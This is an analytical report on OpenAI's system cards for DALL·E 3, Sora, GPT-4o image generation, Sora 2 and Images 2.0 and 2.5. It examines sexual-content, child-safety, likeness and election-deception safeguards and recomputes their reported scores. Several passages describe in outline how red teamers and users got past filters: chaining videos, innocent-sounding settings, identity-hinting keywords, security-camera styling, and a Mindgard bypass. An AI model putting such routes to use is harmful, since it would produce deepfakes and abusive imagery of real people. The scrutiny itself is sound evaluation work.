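The table gives the sexual-content scores from the cards after DALL·E 3. The rows do not form a trend because OpenAI changed the tests and definitions from card to card. The GPT-4o figures include chat-model refusals.

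| Generator and test | Forbidden content avoided or blocked | Permitted content let through | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, nudity and suggestive content | 97.59% | Not reported | "~200" |
| GPT-4o, erotic content, human red teaming | 97.9% | 88.4% | 364 |
| GPT-4o, erotic content, automated red teaming | 99.2% | 85.9% | 927 |
| Sora 2, adult sexual content without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | Not reported |
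| Sora 2, adult sexual content with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | Not reported |
| Images 2.0 | No separate score | Not reported | Not reported |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst, sexual content | 99.48% | Not reported | 193 (arithmetic) |
| Images 2.5 Flare, sexual content | 98.96% | Not reported | 193 (arithmetic) |

Nearly all of Sora's measured protection came from its input checks, which stopped 97.25% of the forbidden samples. Adding the output checks raised this only to 97.59%. OpenAI says it used about 200 samples per category, but a set of exactly 200 can't produce either percentage. If both percentages come from the same set, the smallest that fits has 291 samples, in which 8 would have got past the input checks and 7 past the whole system, so the output checks would have stopped one additional video.

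By working in steps, Sora's red teamers also produced forbidden material that they could not get with a single prompt. They picked the most worrying video they had made so far and used it as the starting point for the next. A test of separate samples could easily miss this weakness. The red teamers also found that prompts for scenes in some innocent-sounding settings weakened the safeguards against erotic content until OpenAI added further protection.

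OpenAI aimed to prevent GPT-4o image generation from producing erotic or sexually exploitative images, with "heightened safeguards" against sexual deepfakes. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described the wider policy as a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to preventing real-world harm. On that view, a sexual image of a real person is a more serious failure than a suggestive drawing of a fictional one.

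OpenAI put erotica and sexual deepfakes into one category when scoring GPT-4o, so the scores don't show whether the heightened safeguards worked better than the ordinary ones. On the human-made examples, chat-model refusals reduced unsafe results from 29 per 1,000 to 21 and raised wrongful refusals from 88 to 116. Wrongful refusals rose much less than they did for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, probably because prohibited sexual content is easier to identify.

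For Sora 2, OpenAI reported separate results for sexual videos with and without a real person's likeness. The filters missed 1.60% of forbidden videos with a likeness and 3.96% of those without one. They also wrongly blocked a smaller share of permitted videos with a likeness. Stricter thresholds alone would normally have increased wrongful blocks, so either the filters were better at judging videos with a likeness or those test videos were easier. OpenAI does not report how many videos it tested.

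### What the category leaves out

A model can score well on tests for blocking nudity and still produce videos that a person might experience as sexual harassment. Sora 2's cameo feature let users give other people permission to put their likeness in videos. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that users were making non-nude fetish videos of women who had opted in, and it wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the app (Fortune, 2025).

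The journalist Katie Notopoulos, whose account Willison quotes on his blog, found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. She recognised it as fetish content when she saw many similar videos on the stranger's profile. Willison doubts that any classifier could protect people from this, because there are so many fetishes. The case also shows that checking videos one at a time is not enough, since the evidence was the pattern across the account. OpenAI searches for such patterns on Sora 2 but published no score for that search. The 98.40% score covers nudity and sexual content, and a video of a clothed pregnant woman would probably not count as either.

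ChatGPT's image generator raised a similar problem with swimwear. WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, often without the women's consent (summarised in Mwende, 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*). The main documented case was a Reddit thread whose title names Google's Gemini, so the evidence against ChatGPT is weaker than the headline suggests. In January 2026, senators cited WIRED's report in the *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as evidence that such misuse disproportionately affects women.

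A test by Reuters in early 2026 is more favourable to OpenAI. Its reporters asked xAI's chatbot Grok for sexualised pictures of people, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests in the second of two rounds. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly identical requests, usually with a warning about consent. The test shows that ChatGPT's safeguards worked against fairly direct requests, whereas the people in the Reddit thread were trading ways around such safeguards.

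Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, examined that harder case. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company's researchers found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised pictures of both invented and real people on 1 January. They informed OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February. OpenAI had released Images 1.5, the version with no known system card, two weeks before the discovery.

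OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that when the BBC covered further work by Mindgard in June, the researchers said another approach still produced nude deepfakes of real people and showed the BBC a new example. The newer pictures, which included nudity and sexual violence, showed adults who did not exist. These few successes show that a determined person could get past the safeguards and that a fix for one method did not stop another from working, but they don't show how often the safeguards fail. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in finding such faults.

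### Images 2.0 and Images 2.5

For Images 2.0, OpenAI named sexual deepfakes as a risk but published no separate score for sexual content. The 27 forbidden pictures its filters missed in instant mode could have come from any category.

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 has a row for sexual content. Unsafe pictures reached the user for 0.52% of the prompts with Sunburst, 1.04% with Flare and 2.07% with Images 2.0. All the percentages in the row fit a set of 193 prompts, with 1, 2 and 4 failures respectively. No improvement on Images 2.0 could have been statistically significant, because even no failures, against four for Images 2.0, would have given a p-value of 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%, which is above the usual 5% limit.

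The product relies far more on blocking for sexual content than for other categories, so there is less to stop someone who gets around the filters. Sunburst's hostile prompts for sexual content ended in a block 89.1% of the time and in a safe picture 10.4% of the time, compared with 21.9% and 77.0% across all categories. OpenAI does not report how many permitted requests, such as medical illustrations or classical nudes, the same filters block.

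It is also unclear where a sexual deepfake would appear in these results. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a mixed category called "other", alongside religious satire and attempts to trick the model. Sunburst's rate of unsafe pictures in that category was 1.64%, about three times its rate for sexual content. Unlike the Sora 2 card, the Images 2.5 card has no separate score for sexual images of real people, although OpenAI lists them among the risks of the new model's realism.

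## How do the cards deal with children and teenagers?

OpenAI has to protect both the children who appear in pictures and the teenagers who use its products, and these problems are largely separate. For example, an adult can upload a photograph of someone else's child, and a 15-year-old can ask for a picture that has no people in it but is too gruesome for someone that age.

The DALL·E 3 card has no section on child safety. The Sora card, published 14 months later, puts child safety first among the specific risks. Uploads are probably one reason, since a product that accepts photographs can receive pictures of real children, including illegal images. Between the two cards, OpenAI (2024) also signed up to Safety by Design, a set of principles drawn up under the leadership of All Tech Is Human and Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. The signatories, including Google, Meta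 and Stability AI, promised to remove child sexual abuse material from their training data, evaluate models for child safety before release and report on their progress every year.

The DALL·E 3 card has no section on child safety, but DALL·E did have some protection. For Sora, OpenAI reused an "existing DALL·E image classifier" that checks for child-safety violations.

### What Sora checked

Sora first checked each upload for known CSAM. Safer, a tool made by Thorn, computes a hash of each file, a short string that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with hashes of known abuse material. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company also looks for matches with material its child-safety team has flagged. OpenAI rejects confirmed matches and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit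 whose CyberTipline is a central reporting service for child exploitation.

Hash matching finds only material that someone has already catalogued, so it misses new pictures. To detect those, OpenAI used a second Thorn product, a classifier that assesses the content of a picture. A third check, a moderation classifier, looked for sexual content involving minors in text, images and video.

OpenAI also built a classifier for Sora that predicts whether a picture shows someone under 18 or the text with it refers to a minor. Sora refused to animate uploaded pictures of children. It could make videos of children described only in words, but with much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content. The difference makes sense because a photograph usually shows a real child, and Sora's rules prohibited depicting real minors.

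The output classifiers scanned two frames per second, so they could miss something that appeared for less than half a second. If they classified a video as unsafe, the whole video was blocked. Human reviewers were a further safeguard. Business customers and developers could have the CSAM scanning removed if they met "rigorous criteria", which the card does not list.

### The under-18 test

OpenAI tested the under-18 classifier on 4,974 images. It wanted the classifier to flag realistic images of children, but not images of adults or non-sexual drawings or cartoons of children. The last two columns compare the accuracy calculated from OpenAI's counts with the accuracy it reported.

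| What the image shows | Images | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Accuracy from the counts | Accuracy as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 958 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI appears to have swapped the printed accuracies for realistic and fictitious adults, apart from a rounding difference of 0.01 points. The error makes the classifier look better on photographs of adults than it was. It wrongly flagged about one in 38 of them, while the printed figure implies about one in 139.

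The classifier missed 34 realistic children, about one in 47. Such a miss might have let someone animate an ordinary photograph of a child, but the other checks still applied, so a miss does not mean that abuse material got through.

Most of the errors were false alarms. The classifier flagged 1,921 images, of which 1,555 showed realistic children, so its precision was 80.95%. Of the 366 false alarms, 323 were fictitious children. OpenAI's policy allowed users to animate a storybook illustration of a child, but the classifier would have blocked about three in ten such requests if the illustrations resembled those in the test. OpenAI called its approach to minors cautious and said it would keep looking for the right balance.

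The precision figure also depends on the mix of images. Nearly a third of the test set showed realistic children, and the share among real uploads may be quite different. If 5% of 10,000 uploaded photographs of people showed children, the error rates in the table would give about 489 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, a precision of 66%. Recall would stay at 97.86%.

### GPT-4o: inventing a child and editing a photograph of one

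With GPT-4o image generation, OpenAI let users generate photorealistic children, within its ordinary content rules, but not edit uploaded photographs of real children. A user could ask for a realistic picture of a girl flying a kite, but could not upload a picture of their daughter and add the kite. OpenAI said the ban on edits applied at launch and that it would consider whether the ban could be safely lifted. It also tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors, which users might otherwise have requested by name without uploading a photograph.

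OpenAI also tightened the CSAM checks. It ran Thorn's classifier on the images GPT-4o generated as well as on uploads, and said that a confirmed match with known CSAM would lead to a ban in addition to a report.

To enforce the ban on edits, OpenAI adapted Sora's under-18 classifier into one with three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult and photorealistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child should receive the "child" label, so the ban covers most family photographs. OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images.

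| Label | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The classifier correctly identified 97% of the children, missing about 33, but only 77.6% of the adults, mislabelling about 206. OpenAI does not break these errors down, but the first row shows that the classifier failed to recognise only about 1% of the photorealistic people as such. That is about 20 pictures, or at most about 30 allowing for rounding. Even if all of them showed adults, the classifier must have labelled at least 175 adults, or about 19%, as children.

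In Sora's test, the equivalent error rate was 2.6%. Part of the increase is deliberate, because OpenAI tuned the new classifier to treat borderline cases as children. That should also have raised recall, the share of children it caught, but recall was slightly lower than Sora's 97.86%. The new test may have included more pictures that are hard to classify, such as those of adults in their late teens and early twenties. Readers can't tell from the two cards whether this explains the results, because OpenAI did not run both classifiers on the same images.

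An adult who looks young and is misclassified as a child can't edit their own photograph, even to change the background of a portrait. OpenAI accepts in the addendum that this will happen to some "younger-looking adults", and its section on child safety describes no way for them to correct the mistake. This drawback is reasonable if the alternative is letting people alter photographs of real children, but it is a good deal larger than the addendum suggests when it calls the classifiers "highly accurate".

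In the Sora card, OpenAI acknowledged research showing that age-prediction models can be racially biased and may systematically underestimate the ages of people from certain racial groups. Adults in those groups would then meet more refusals. Overestimating some children's ages would be worse for safety, because the classifier would let more of their photographs through. OpenAI promised to study this bias over the following months. The GPT-4o addendum, published three and a half months later, does not mention race in connection with the classifier, and neither card breaks the results down by race.

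### Fewer numbers in the later cards

OpenAI published no comparable test for the generators that followed. The Sora 2 card refers readers to the first Sora card for details of OpenAI's CSAM safeguards. The results table in the Sora 2 card has six rows, and the two on sexual content cover only adults. The Images 2.0 card has no child-safety section. OpenAI writes there that it runs "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors", but reports no results from them.

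The card for Images 2.5 repeats the same sentence, again without results, and none of the nine policy areas in its results table is about minors. OpenAI says it uses classifiers to exclude or reduce sexual content involving minors in the training data. Neither of these cards addresses editing photographs of children, so readers cannot tell whether the GPT-4o ban still applies.

The law explains some of these omissions. Producing or possessing CSAM is a crime, so a tester can't simply try to generate it and count the successes, as OpenAI does with violent pictures. OpenAI says it follows Thorn's recommendations for red teaming in this area and stays within legal restrictions. But OpenAI can test an age classifier on ordinary photographs, as it did twice, and the law does not stop it from publishing newer results.

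### The CSAM Image Classifier Model Card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*, its first card in this series about a tool that detects images instead of generating them. It is a model card in the older sense because it describes a component that other organisations will build into their own systems. OpenAI offers the classifier free to vetted organisations.

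The classifier examines what a picture looks like, so it can flag material that no hash library contains, and it gives each picture a risk score to help human reviewers decide what to look at first. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports OpenAI's claim that this is the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for whether CSAM may be AI-generated. Such a signal could help investigators tell whether a picture shows a real child who needs to be found, but an error could lead them to overlook that child.

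The main results come from OpenAI's own evaluation on images users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising precision from 10% to about 19%.

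The gain matters to reviewers because it roughly halves the number of these pictures they must look at. It does not measure the classifier's recall, because the comparison leaves out abusive images that both tools miss. The test also used uploaded images, so the 48% does not show how well the classifier would check an image generator's output.

Three early partners also reported results, but their figures measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision only for those flags. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that depends on the company's banning rules. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children, which is a form of recall. OpenAI's under-18 classifiers had trouble with this type of picture, though they had the different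 task of judging age.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that fewer than five classifiers for new CSAM are on sale, that most of those that platforms disclose using are Thorn's or Google's, and that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests. Thorn's classifier is central to the safeguards for both Sora and GPT-4o, but neither system card gives its error rate. OpenAI's new model card includes sections on demographic performance and known limitations, which is more than it offered for its own age classifiers.

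### Reports to NCMEC

When OpenAI identifies CSAM or child endangerment on its platforms, it files a CyberTipline report, which may include the material and information about the user and the victim. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement. The 2024 figures in the table come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of press coverage. The other figures come from OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* web page.

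| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January to June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports rose 79-fold in the first year and by another 69% in the second. Part of the first increase probably comes from a change in how OpenAI files reports. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and just under one in 2025, so the amount of content reported rose only 23-fold. More users and better detection would also push the totals up.

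OpenAI explains that these totals include both uploads of CSAM and requests for it, so they don't measure how many such pictures its generators made. A report may concern an old photograph that someone uploaded to ChatGPT or a request that ChatGPT refused. OpenAI adds that the same user or picture can appear in several reports, and that it files supplementary reports in the most serious cases, such as continuing abuse of a child. A rise in the totals could therefore mean that the safeguards are catching more, that more people are trying to misuse the products, or both.

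NCMEC has trouble separating these cases too. *The Work Never Stops*, NCMEC's first look at the data for 2025, counts more than 133,000 reports that indicated a connection with generative AI but lacked enough information to determine how anyone had used it. That count covers reports from all companies. Mindgard's pictures from June 2026 don't test the checks for children either, because they show adults.

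OpenAI changed its response to such requests in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that when someone tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT, the system now shows a warning, removes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and directs the person to specialist help. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the authorities. OpenAI developed the warnings with organisations including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse.

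### Teenagers as users

OpenAI bars children under 13 from all its services, but its rules for teenagers have varied by product. Teenagers could use GPT-4o image generation, with extra limits on self-harm, extremism and other age-inappropriate content for anyone OpenAI believed might be under 18. Sora, released three and a half months earlier, was for adults only. OpenAI presented this restriction as part of a gradual approach to the risks of video.

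Sora 2 opened video generation to teenagers. OpenAI set stricter thresholds for users it believed to be under 18 and gave them more protective privacy settings by default, with limits on the use of their likeness and on unwanted contact from adults. It introduced parental controls at the same time. It also filtered the public feed for users of all ages to keep it suitable for teenagers.

Some of these safeguards work only if OpenAI knows how old the user is. If it mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, the adult thresholds apply. The card does not explain how OpenAI decided who might be a minor, and it lists age prediction among the features the company was still investing in. The filtered feed avoids this problem because it is the same for all users.

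Another safeguard depends on who appears in the video rather than who makes it. If the classifiers detected a possible minor in an uploaded picture or a cameo, Sora 2 applied even tighter limits to every video made from it. Those limits would also have applied to an adult who looked young, but the adult could still make videos, a milder result than GPT-4o's refusal to edit.

OpenAI asked its red teamers to test Sora 2's youth-safety policies but published no results for those policies. The scores in the card therefore don't show how much more forbidden material the stricter thresholds for teenagers stopped, or how many permitted requests they blocked.

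The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe no safeguards for teenage users. OpenAI has since introduced protections for teenagers mainly across ChatGPT as a whole. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections and learning features (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, 2026). Two months later the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The allegations the newspaper describes concern conversations with the chatbot, not its images.

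## How have the rules on depicting real people changed?

OpenAI's rules on depicting real adults have changed direction twice. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI tried to block pictures of all public figures. For GPT-4o image generation, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they objected. Six months later, for Sora 2, it blocked public figures again and let users depict a real person only with that person's consent.

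| Generator | Public figures requested in a prompt | Uploaded pictures of real adults |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | Not allowed | No uploads |
| Sora (December 2024) | Names removed from the prompt | A small group of users only |
| GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) | Allowed unless the person opts out | Editing allowed |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Not allowed, though videos of dead public figures appeared | Restricted at launch; consenting users could appear through cameos |
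| Images 2.0 and 2.5 (April and September 2026) | No specific rule in the cards | No specific rule in the cards, but deepfakes prohibited |

### DALL·E 3: blocking every public figure

An early version of DALL·E 3 could reliably draw public figures when users asked for them by name, and it sometimes drew one when given a vague request such as "a famous pop-star". In the early trial, about 3,500 pictures, or roughly 2.6%, showed public figures, which led OpenAI to add more safeguards.

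Removing names from prompts did not fully stop DALL·E 3 from depicting public figures. ChatGPT changed "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" to "a political leader on a beach in Hawaii", and LeBron James to "a professional basketball player". OpenAI uses these prompts to show that an early version of DALL·E 3 could draw a public figure nobody had explicitly requested, probably because the model had learned to associate some descriptions with the people who most often appear in matching photographs. Red teamers exploited the same weakness by using keywords that hinted at a person's identity, much as they could use "red liquid" in place of "blood".

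OpenAI tested the safeguards on two sets of 500 prompts. GPT-4 wrote one set, with every prompt asking for a public figure. A classifier picked out the pictures with faces, GPT-4 identified the faces, and human reviewers checked its answers. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the pictures from the early version and in none from the released version.

The early rate is surprisingly low for a model that could reliably draw celebrities, probably because the early version already had some safeguards. The rate is also a share of the pictures generated, and OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 prompts produced one. Even if all 500 did, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The scoring may also have missed some real people, such as local politicians whom neither GPT-4 nor the reviewers recognised.

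The other 500 prompts came from the early trial, and OpenAI chose them because they were likely to produce public figures. Their requests for public figures were less explicit than those in GPT-4's prompts. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which includes the output filter, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced a picture without one, so roughly one in 50 of the pictures showed a public figure.

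OpenAI does not give the early version's score on these prompts, so readers can't tell how much the new safeguards helped. It also does not report how many of the refusals were justified. The system refused almost 63% of a set of prompts drawn from real use, and some of those users may not have wanted an image of a public figure.

The ban also had a drawback when it worked as intended. When OpenAI tested a prompt for an artistic picture of Nelson Mandela in a superhero's costume, ChatGPT replaced his name with "a well-respected elderly black politician". The same rule would have prevented a teacher from generating a picture of Mandela for a lesson about him.

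### Sora: names and uploaded faces

OpenAI kept this approach for text prompts in Sora. A language model rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures, and OpenAI expected the rewriting to also reduce the risk to private people whose names users typed.

Removing a name from a prompt does nothing when the user uploads a photograph that already shows the person's face. OpenAI called such uploads "a vector of potential misuse", and red teamers had shown that users could turn harmless ones into deepfakes. But artists told the company that animating pictures of people was a powerful tool. OpenAI therefore gave the feature to a limited group and monitored how they used it.

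The Sora system card describes two checks for misuse of a person's likeness. One flags prompts that could produce a harmful deepfake, so that videos of recognisable people receive close review. The other flags attempts to alter or depict someone in a harmful or misleading way. The card gives no scores for either check, although OpenAI had published two tests of its public-figure safeguards for DALL·E 3.

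Sora's rules prohibited using another person's likeness without permission, but OpenAI did not build a way for people to record their consent until Sora 2.

### GPT-4o: allowed unless the person opts out

GPT-4o could often draw a public figure from a text prompt alone. In March 2025, OpenAI decided to allow this for adult public figures, with the same safeguards it already used when people edited uploaded photographs. A user could ask for a realistic picture of a president driving a tractor, but not for a pornographic picture of the president. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

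OpenAI justified the change by citing "educational, historical, satirical and political speech". The change also made the rules more consistent, because GPT-4o could edit uploaded photographs of adults, and a user could have got around a ban on names by uploading a press photograph.

In a statement quoted by the technology site BGR, OpenAI said it created the opt-out list so that anyone its models can depict could "decide for themselves". BGR objected that ChatGPT had made it easier than ever to produce realistic fake photos of celebrities that could manipulate public opinion. It rejected satire as a justification because political cartoonists could already mock politicians without such a tool.

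This is a weak argument against letting people who can't draw make satire, but a stronger one against photorealism. BGR accepts that viewers know how to interpret an obviously stylised picture of a president. OpenAI could have allowed cartoons and paintings of public figures while blocking photorealistic images. It had a similar rule for public figures under 18, and tried to block only photorealistic images of them. Such a rule for adults would have allowed much of the satire OpenAI wanted to permit, though it would have excluded realistic historical scenes.

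An opt-out also leaves it to the person depicted to learn that the list exists and ask to join it. Many people will do so only after seeing a fake picture of themselves, when copies may already have spread. A list of public figures would do little for a private person whose photograph a classmate uploads. A politician who dislikes satire can also opt out and prevent the political speech that OpenAI gave as a reason for the change.

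In the addendum, OpenAI does not explain how people opt out, how it checks their identity or whether the opt-out covers uploaded photographs. It reports no scores for public figures, so readers can't tell how often the opt-out worked.

### Sora 2: consent before depiction

For Sora 2, OpenAI reversed the default. At launch, OpenAI did not support making videos of public figures from text, and it blocked videos of all other real people except users who had consented through the cameo feature. Videos of real people went through further classifiers for non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

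OpenAI attributes its caution to the realism of Sora 2's video and sound, which raised concerns about likeness and deception. That realism may justify a stricter rule for video than for still pictures, since a fake video can show someone apparently confessing to a crime in their own voice. But still pictures can also deceive people, and OpenAI does not explain in the Sora 2 card why public figures should have to opt out of being shown in pictures when other people had to opt in to being shown in videos.

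Cameos gave OpenAI a record that a person had agreed to appear, which a photograph cannot provide. But people who agree to appear in friends' videos have not agreed to every possible video, and some women found fetish videos of themselves.

None of the six scores in the card measures the rule on consent. OpenAI asked red teamers to test the likeness policies and published a score for sexual videos that use a person's likeness, but that score doesn't measure how often the filters recognised a real person who had not agreed to appear. Any weakness could affect many people quickly, because Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

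### The disputes over actors and the dead

The block on real people did not always work. Within three weeks of the launch, some Sora 2 videos had reproduced the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. He alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and on 20 October 2025 they published a joint statement with OpenAI and several talent organisations. According to SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI's policy had required people to opt in from the start, and the company regretted these "unintentional generations".

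By this account, the policy was sound but the filters failed. OpenAI promised stronger safeguards for people who had not opted in, and The Decoder reports that it also promised to handle complaints quickly. The signatories also supported the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Cranston welcomed the changes. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, he said he had been concerned "not just for myself, but for all performers".

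The imitation of Cranston's voice shows a gap in the published safeguards. The output filters that OpenAI describes check speech using audio transcripts, which contain the words but not the sound of the voice, so a transcript can't show that a video imitates a particular actor's voice. OpenAI may have had another check for voices, but the card does not describe one.

Dead people posed a different problem because they cannot consent through a cameo. The Sora 2 card's rule on public figures makes no exception for them, but users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his daughter Bernice King objected. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 October that OpenAI had paused videos of him in response to what the company called "disrespectful depictions". In a joint statement with King's estate, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards for historical figures but argued that there were free-speech interests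 in depicting them.

*OpenAI Tightens Sora Protections to Guard Likenesses and Voices* reports that the families of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin also raised concerns. It describes the opt-in rule as covering a living person's voice or likeness. The estates of historical figures could ask OpenAI to remove or block depictions, according to *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

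OpenAI therefore ended up with an opt-in for the living and something close to GPT-4o's opt-out for the dead. There is a reasonable case for treating them differently, since a history teacher might want a video of Abraham Lincoln, who can't give permission. But the opt-out protects the dead only if someone has the authority and resources to object, and usually only after an offensive video has appeared. Martin Luther King Jr. has an active estate, but many of his contemporaries do not.

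Now that Sora has closed, the cameo rules no longer apply to a live product. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the end date for developer access. Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished part of Field's article, highlighted civil-society criticism that people harmed by Sora had no redress. OpenAI plans to permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period, but this won't remove copies that people have already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

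### The image cards of 2026

In the cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, OpenAI warns about political as well as sexual deepfakes of real people, which it says violate its usage policies. Neither card has a section on public figures or mentions an opt-out, so readers can't tell whether the GPT-4o rule still applies.

The warning does not define a deepfake, so it does not settle the question. A realistic picture of a prime minister could be harmless satire if it shows them dressed as a medieval king, but it could mislead voters if it shows them taking a bribe. In 2025, OpenAI cited satire and political speech as reasons to allow pictures of public figures, but its 2026 cards do not explain how its filters separate those uses from political deepfakes.

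The rules on depicting real people matter more now that the product can look up recent public figures and save a person as a reference. OpenAI built consent into Sora 2's cameos, but the system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe no equivalent for still images.

### Deceptive elections and invented events

A picture can deceive people without showing anyone famous. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3, the system refused many requests for misleading realistic pictures or produced unconvincing ones. But red teamers could get around this by asking for a different style, such as grainy black-and-white security-camera footage. The poor image quality made invented scenes more believable, perhaps because people expect real security footage to look bad. The red teamers also produced realistic pictures of made-up events, including political ones. They had less success with official documents and concluded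 that other software was still better for forging them.

For Sora, OpenAI built a filter for deceptive election content, aimed at videos showing fraudulent, unethical or illegal activity. The filter is a language model that examines prompts and uploads, and Sora does not generate the video if the filter flags the request. OpenAI also used classifiers to flag visual styles, such as security footage, that could make an election video misleading, and it scanned one frame per second of each finished video.

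On about 500 synthetic prompts, the election filter had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80%. These figures do not show how often it blocked harmless prompts, because OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 were deceptive. The missing number matters, as this formula shows:

share of harmless prompts flagged = recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1) × deceptive prompts ÷ harmless prompts

If half the prompts were deceptive, the filter would have caught about 246 of those 250. With a precision of 88.80%, it would have flagged about 277 prompts in total, including about 31 (12%) of the 250 harmless ones.

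Deceptive prompts are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If the same error rates applied to 100,000 prompts, of which one in 1,000 was deceptive, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive prompts | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 12,377 | 87,523 | 99,900 |

Only 98 of the 12,475 flags, or about 0.8%, would be correct. The filter would catch nearly every deceptive prompt, but for each one it caught, more than 120 users would lose a legitimate video.

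This result depends heavily on the assumption that half the test prompts were deceptive. If only 10% were, the filter would have flagged about 1.4% of the harmless prompts, and about 7% of its flags in ordinary use would be correct. The harmless test prompts may also have been unusually difficult, for example because they described real election coverage. A filter that mistakes legitimate election reports for deceptive ones would rarely make that mistake with videos unrelated to elections. The example is therefore a better guide to what might happen to people making videos about elections than to Sora's users as a whole.

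OpenAI reported how well Sora 2's filters handled "violative political persuasion", a category it does not define in the card. The filters blocked 95.52% of the forbidden videos, missing about one in 22, and let through 98.67% of the permitted ones, wrongly blocking about one in 75. The rate of wrongful blocks comes directly from the card, without assuming a mix of test videos. At these rates, if one video in 1,000 broke the rule, about 7% of the blocked videos would be real violations.

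The two tests used different material, so the lower recall does not show that Sora 2's filter was worse than Sora's. Political persuasion may also include videos with no false claims.

The card for Images 2.5 has a row for political content, another category that OpenAI does not define. Unsafe pictures reached the user for 0.35% of the hostile prompts with Sunburst, 0.71% with Flare and 1.06% with Images 2.0. All the percentages in the row fit a set of 282 prompts, with one, two and three unsafe pictures respectively, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

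Most of the hostile political prompts produced a picture that OpenAI counted as safe. With Sunburst, 90.4% did, and the filters blocked 9.2%. For sexual content, these proportions were almost exactly reversed. The model may have been better at turning political requests into harmless pictures. Political violations may also be harder for a grader to recognise. A grader can see nudity in the picture, but whether a realistic photograph of a ballot box in a river is deceptive depends on whether the event happened.

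Independent testers got much worse results from Sora 2. NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks misinformation, asked for videos based on 20 false claims, and Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sora* that the model produced realistic videos for 16 of them. Five of the 20 claims came from Russian disinformation operations. According to The Decoder, all the claims had circulated online between 24 September and 10 October 2025. Marketplace's *Sora 2's disinformation problem* (2025) reports that the claims included election fraud in a foreign country and immigration officers detaining a toddler.

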